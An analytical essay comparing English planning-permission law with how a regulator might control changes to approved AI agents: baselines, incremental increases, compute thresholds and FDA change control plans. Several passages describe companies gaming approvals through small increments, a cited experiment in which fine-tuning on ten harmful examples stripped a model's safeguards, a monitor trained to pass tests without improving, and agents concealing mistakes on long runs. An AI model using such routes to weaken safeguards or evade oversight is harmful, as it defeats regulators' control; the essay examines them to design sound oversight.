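The solar developer had good reason to worry about holding two inconsistent permissions. In 1967 a developer obtained permission for 401 homes at Aberdyfi in Wales, on a single master plan. Over the next five decades builders completed only 41 and used later permissions to depart from the plan in several places.

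The Supreme Court held in *Hillside* (2022) that the owner could no longer build the rest of the estate under the 1967 permission. A permission for an estate normally covers one complete scheme. A developer can't keep building parts of that scheme after work under another permission has made it physically impossible to complete.

A section 73 grant leaves the original permission in place. This usually does little harm, because a developer cannot build two complete estates on the same field. But an AI company could run two versions of an agent at once. If the regulator approved 10-hour runs for up to 1 million users and left the first approval in place, the company might claim the right to serve 1 million users under each. It could also assign each customer to whichever approval had the weaker safeguards for that customer's kind of work.

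The simplest solution is for a new approval to replace the old one as soon as the company starts using it. If the company needs a few weeks to move its customers across, the limit on users should cover both versions together, and the company should log which approval applied to each run.

### Sections 96A and 73B

Developers can also change a permission under section 96A of the Act. Parliament has legislated for a third route, which was not yet in force in March 2026.

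| | Section 96A | Section 73 | Section 73B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Description and conditions | Conditions only | Description and conditions |
| Limit on the change | It must not be material | It must not conflict with the description | The effect must not be "substantially different" |
| Baseline | The permission as first granted, counting earlier section 96A changes | None for the size of the change | The original permission |
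| Result | The council amends the existing permission | The council grants a new permission | The council grants a new permission |

Section 96A is for minor corrections, such as moving a window slightly on a drawing. Nothing at present covers a modest but material change to the description. If the operative part specifies "300 homes" and the developer wants 306, the council may think six more homes is too large a change for section 96A, and *Finney* rules out section 73. The developer then has to make a new application for the whole scheme.

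The *Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023* would fill that gap with section 73B. In *Next phase of reforms to accelerate growth and housebuilding*, his letter to council leaders as Housing Secretary, Reed (2025) promised to bring the section into force through regulations and to publish guidance on all three routes. Birketts' *A New Dawn for Local Plans* points out that the regulations of March 2026, which brought other parts of the Act into force, left out section 73B. A developer who wants to rely on it should check whether later regulations have brought it into force.

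In the meantime, some developers combine the two routes. Tozers mentions using section 96A to remove a conflict with the description, then section 73 to make the larger change. For example, a developer might first persuade the council that moving the words "300 homes" from the description into a condition is not a material change, since the number stays the same. It could then apply under section 73 to raise the number in the condition to 350. The two steps together avoid the limit in *Finney*, though each may be lawful.

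An AI company could do the same with its list of tools. It might ask to move the list from the operative part into a condition, describe this as tidying up, and then a month later ask to add a payments tool. The regulator should treat moving any limit out of the operative part as a material change, because the limit becomes easier to remove even though its content is the same.

Reed was also worried about developers who use section 73 to renegotiate what they agreed to in return for permission. A developer often signs a legal agreement to provide some affordable homes and may later claim that it can no longer afford them. Reed told councils to scrutinise such attempts carefully and to give appropriate weight to the harm of losing the homes. He added that section 73B is not meant to make these reductions easier.

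### When a change needs a new assessment

A successful section 73 application produces a new planning permission, so the rules on environmental impact assessment apply to it as they do to any other application. If the project is of a type that may need an assessment, the council has to consider again whether it does. If the developer wrote an environmental statement for the original permission, the council decides whether that statement is still adequate, as it does for reserved matters. A change to a shop's opening hours may not need new environmental information, but a change that lets a quarry send out twice as many lorries probably will.

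The council must also consider the whole development as changed, not just the change, when it decides whether the project is large enough to need an assessment. The High Court held this in *Baker* (2009), which concerned a composting site in Somerset. If the threshold were 5 hectares and councils measured only each extension, a company could add 20 hectares in five extensions of 4 hectares each without an assessment.

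The Rochdale judgments suggest that an AI regulator should check whether a requested change stays within what was originally assessed. Testers assessed the example permission at its limits, including runs of 8 hours. A request for 9-hour runs goes beyond that, so the company should provide new evidence even though the increase is only an eighth. Testers might not have to repeat every test, but they should at least check whether the agent becomes less reliable in the ninth hour. A request to change the format of the logs sent to the regulator stays within the original assessment.

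### Four modest increases

A company could apply to raise the limit on unsupervised runs by 25%, show that the agent has worked well, and return a few months later for another 25%.

| Application | New limit | Increase on the previous limit | Increase on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 hours | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 12.5 hours | 25% | 56% |
| Third | 15.6 hours | 25% | 95% |
| Fourth | 19.5 hours | 25% | 144% |

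After *n* increases, each at a rate *r*, the limit rises from 8 hours to 8(1 + *r*)ⁿ hours. Smaller increases can reach the same limit but take longer. A company that got a 5% increase every month would raise the limit by about 80% in a year.

When several limits are raised, the effects multiply. If the company also raised the number of users by 25% each time, it would have about 2.4 million after four applications. If each user ran an agent once a day for the maximum length, the agents would work almost 48 million hours a day, about six times the original 8 million. A regulator that considered users and hours in separate applications might never see that figure.

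Officials can drift like this without being careless. When the company applies for 19.5 hours, it already has the right to 15.6, so the decision only affects the extra 3.9 hours. Councils face the same situation because they normally take account of what a developer could build anyway. It also seems unfair to refuse the fourth increase after allowing three of the same proportion.

Measuring each increase against a fixed baseline shows the total change. Suppose the law allowed a quick procedure for increases of up to 30%. All four increases would qualify if each were measured against the previous limit. But if they were measured against the original 8 hours, the company could use the quick procedure only up to 10.4 hours, so the second application would need a full review.

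Section 73B uses a fixed baseline of this kind. The developer has to compare its proposal with an "existing permission", which cannot be one granted under section 73 or section 73B. The baseline also excludes earlier changes made under section 96A. A developer who has already changed the scheme three times must therefore show that the scheme after a fourth change is not substantially different from what the council first approved.

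The council's review of the details is narrower. The developer can name earlier permissions in the same series, and the council then considers only how the new proposal differs from the original and from each of those permissions. If the company in the example permission already had approval for 1.25 million users and now wanted longer runs, the regulator could not reconsider the number of users, so the company would not have to defend that change twice. But the regulator would still have to include the extra users when deciding whether the overall effect was substantially different from that of the original permission.

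For AI, the last version that testers fully assessed would sometimes be a better baseline than the one originally approved. After two years, testers might have examined a version with 12-hour runs more thoroughly than anyone examined the first. If nobody used the original agent any more, comparing new proposals with it would make little sense. The last fully assessed version may be later than the original and earlier than the last one the regulator approved. The company could then reset the baseline by paying for a full assessment, but not by collecting small approvals.

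Percentages are an unreliable measure of danger even with a good baseline. If agents become much more likely to conceal mistakes after five hours, an increase from 4 hours to 5 may be harmless, but a further 25% increase may not be. The 30% limit in this example would only determine how closely the regulator examines a request.

### How AI laws define a changed model

American lawmakers have mostly measured changes to AI models by the computing power used to make them. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does much the same.

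Adding up the operations in this way means that a series of small improvements can take a model over the threshold. A company that trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and then improves it three times, using 0.1 × 10²⁶ each time, crosses the threshold with the third improvement, when the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the total doesn't help in deciding when a model already over the threshold has changed enough to need another review.

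California requires a developer to publish a new report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law does not define "substantially", so the developer is the first to judge whether its own update qualifies. This may be tolerable when the developer only has to publish a report. If it instead lost permission to sell the product until the regulator had reviewed it, it would have a strong incentive to call every update minor.

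The European Commission is more exact about companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on the duties of a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easy to check, but a company could make four modifications of 30% each, using more computing power in total than the original training, without any of them exceeding the threshold, so the rule works only if the Commission adds modifications together.

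The computing power used in a modification is also a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents and made the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests that it had previously refused. Some training on harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less severely. Developers have had three years to improve their defences, so the same ten examples might not work today, but the experiment still shows that a modification using very little computing power can be important for safety.

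### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. The manufacturer of an AI program that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke may want to retrain it as more scans become available. If every new version needed a fresh application, the manufacturer might leave a worse version in use for months.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA an express power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application, provided that it follows the plan. The agency's guidance, completed in December 2024, asks for three parts:

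- **Description of modifications:** exactly what the manufacturer intends to change, such as retraining the program on scans from another make of machine.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the program and test the result, and what scores a new version must reach before hospitals receive it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

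The plan sets parameters for later changes to the product. The FDA recommends including only a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also expects the device to keep its intended use, so a plan for the stroke program could not turn it into one that diagnoses cancer. A manufacturer that wants to depart from the plan will often need a new application.

Congress also fixed the baseline, and experience with other devices suggests why that was sensible. Many devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, which may have qualified through a still earlier one. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared this way, without a clinical trial, through 95 devices over more than five decades. The manufacturer had recalled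 the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery.

Under the 2022 law, a manufacturer that compares its product with a device that has a change control plan must use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one later changed under the plan. The rule leaves older chains of equivalence in place, but it prevents changes the FDA never reviewed individually from becoming the standard for the next device.

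The EU's AI Act has a related rule for systems it classes as high-risk, though its duties for those systems do not apply yet. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

A change control plan would suit some parts of the example permission well. The company will need to retrain its monitor often, because attackers will keep inventing new methods. The regulator could approve monthly retraining in advance, on condition that each new monitor stops at least 90% of simulated attacks and catches every type of attack that the old one caught reliably. The regulator would have to keep some of the simulated attacks secret, because otherwise the company could train the monitor to pass the test without making it better at catching other attacks.

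Replacing the agent's underlying model is much harder to plan for. The stroke program has one job, and a hospital can compare its answers with what doctors later find. A general-purpose agent may gain abilities that nobody thought to include in the plan. Good results on bookkeeping tasks would be little evidence of whether a new model had become better at breaking into computers. The company could still use a plan for routine updates, but the plan should end as soon as an update exceeds the permission's limits on loss or capability.

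### New tools, further training and weaker safeguards

English law distinguishes between changes that affect the description of the development and those that affect only its conditions. This distinction works reasonably well for buildings, because the description usually covers what matters most to the neighbours. For an AI agent, a change to the description or the conditions could create a serious new risk.

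*New tools* are the easiest to classify. Adding a payments tool would need a new first-stage approval, because the operative part does not allow such a tool. Replacing one web browser with another would not need a new approval if the agent could reach the same sites and take the same actions. But connecting the agent to customers' bank accounts should count as adding a new tool, even if it uses the existing browser.

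*Further training* is more like the new design in *Armstrong*. The product would still match the description of a hosted agent with three tools, just as the redesigned house was still a single dwelling. Unlike a council comparing drawings of the old and new houses, a regulator cannot judge a retrained model from a description, so the company should check how often the model refuses harmful requests before each update, as well as testing loss and capability.

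The baseline for comparison also matters. Suppose the permission requires a full review when a model scores more than 5 points above the assessed version on a capability index, and each update adds 4 points. If updates are compared with the last fully assessed model, the second is 8 points higher and triggers a review. If each update is compared only with the one before it, none triggers a review, and after five updates the model scores 20 points higher than the version that testers examined.

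*Weaker safeguards* would not normally change the description, so under section 73 a company could ask for any reduction, including the removal of its monitor. These requests can also look smaller than they are. Lowering the standard for a monitor from stopping 90% of attacks to stopping 80% would double the number that succeed, from 10 in every 100 to 20, though the company may present it as a ten-point adjustment. Lowering the standard from 98% to 96% would also double the number, from 2 in every 100 to 4.

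The regulator should therefore judge a change in safeguards by the failures it allows, and test the agent again with the weaker safeguards. If the results are worse than those that justified the first approval, the company would have to reduce the risk in some other way. Reed's advice on affordable homes is useful when the company's reason is cost. The regulator can accept that a monitor has become too expensive without accepting that customers and the public should bear the extra risk. It could approve a cheaper monitor for shorter runs and fewer users, and let the company keep the original limits if it keeps the better monitor.
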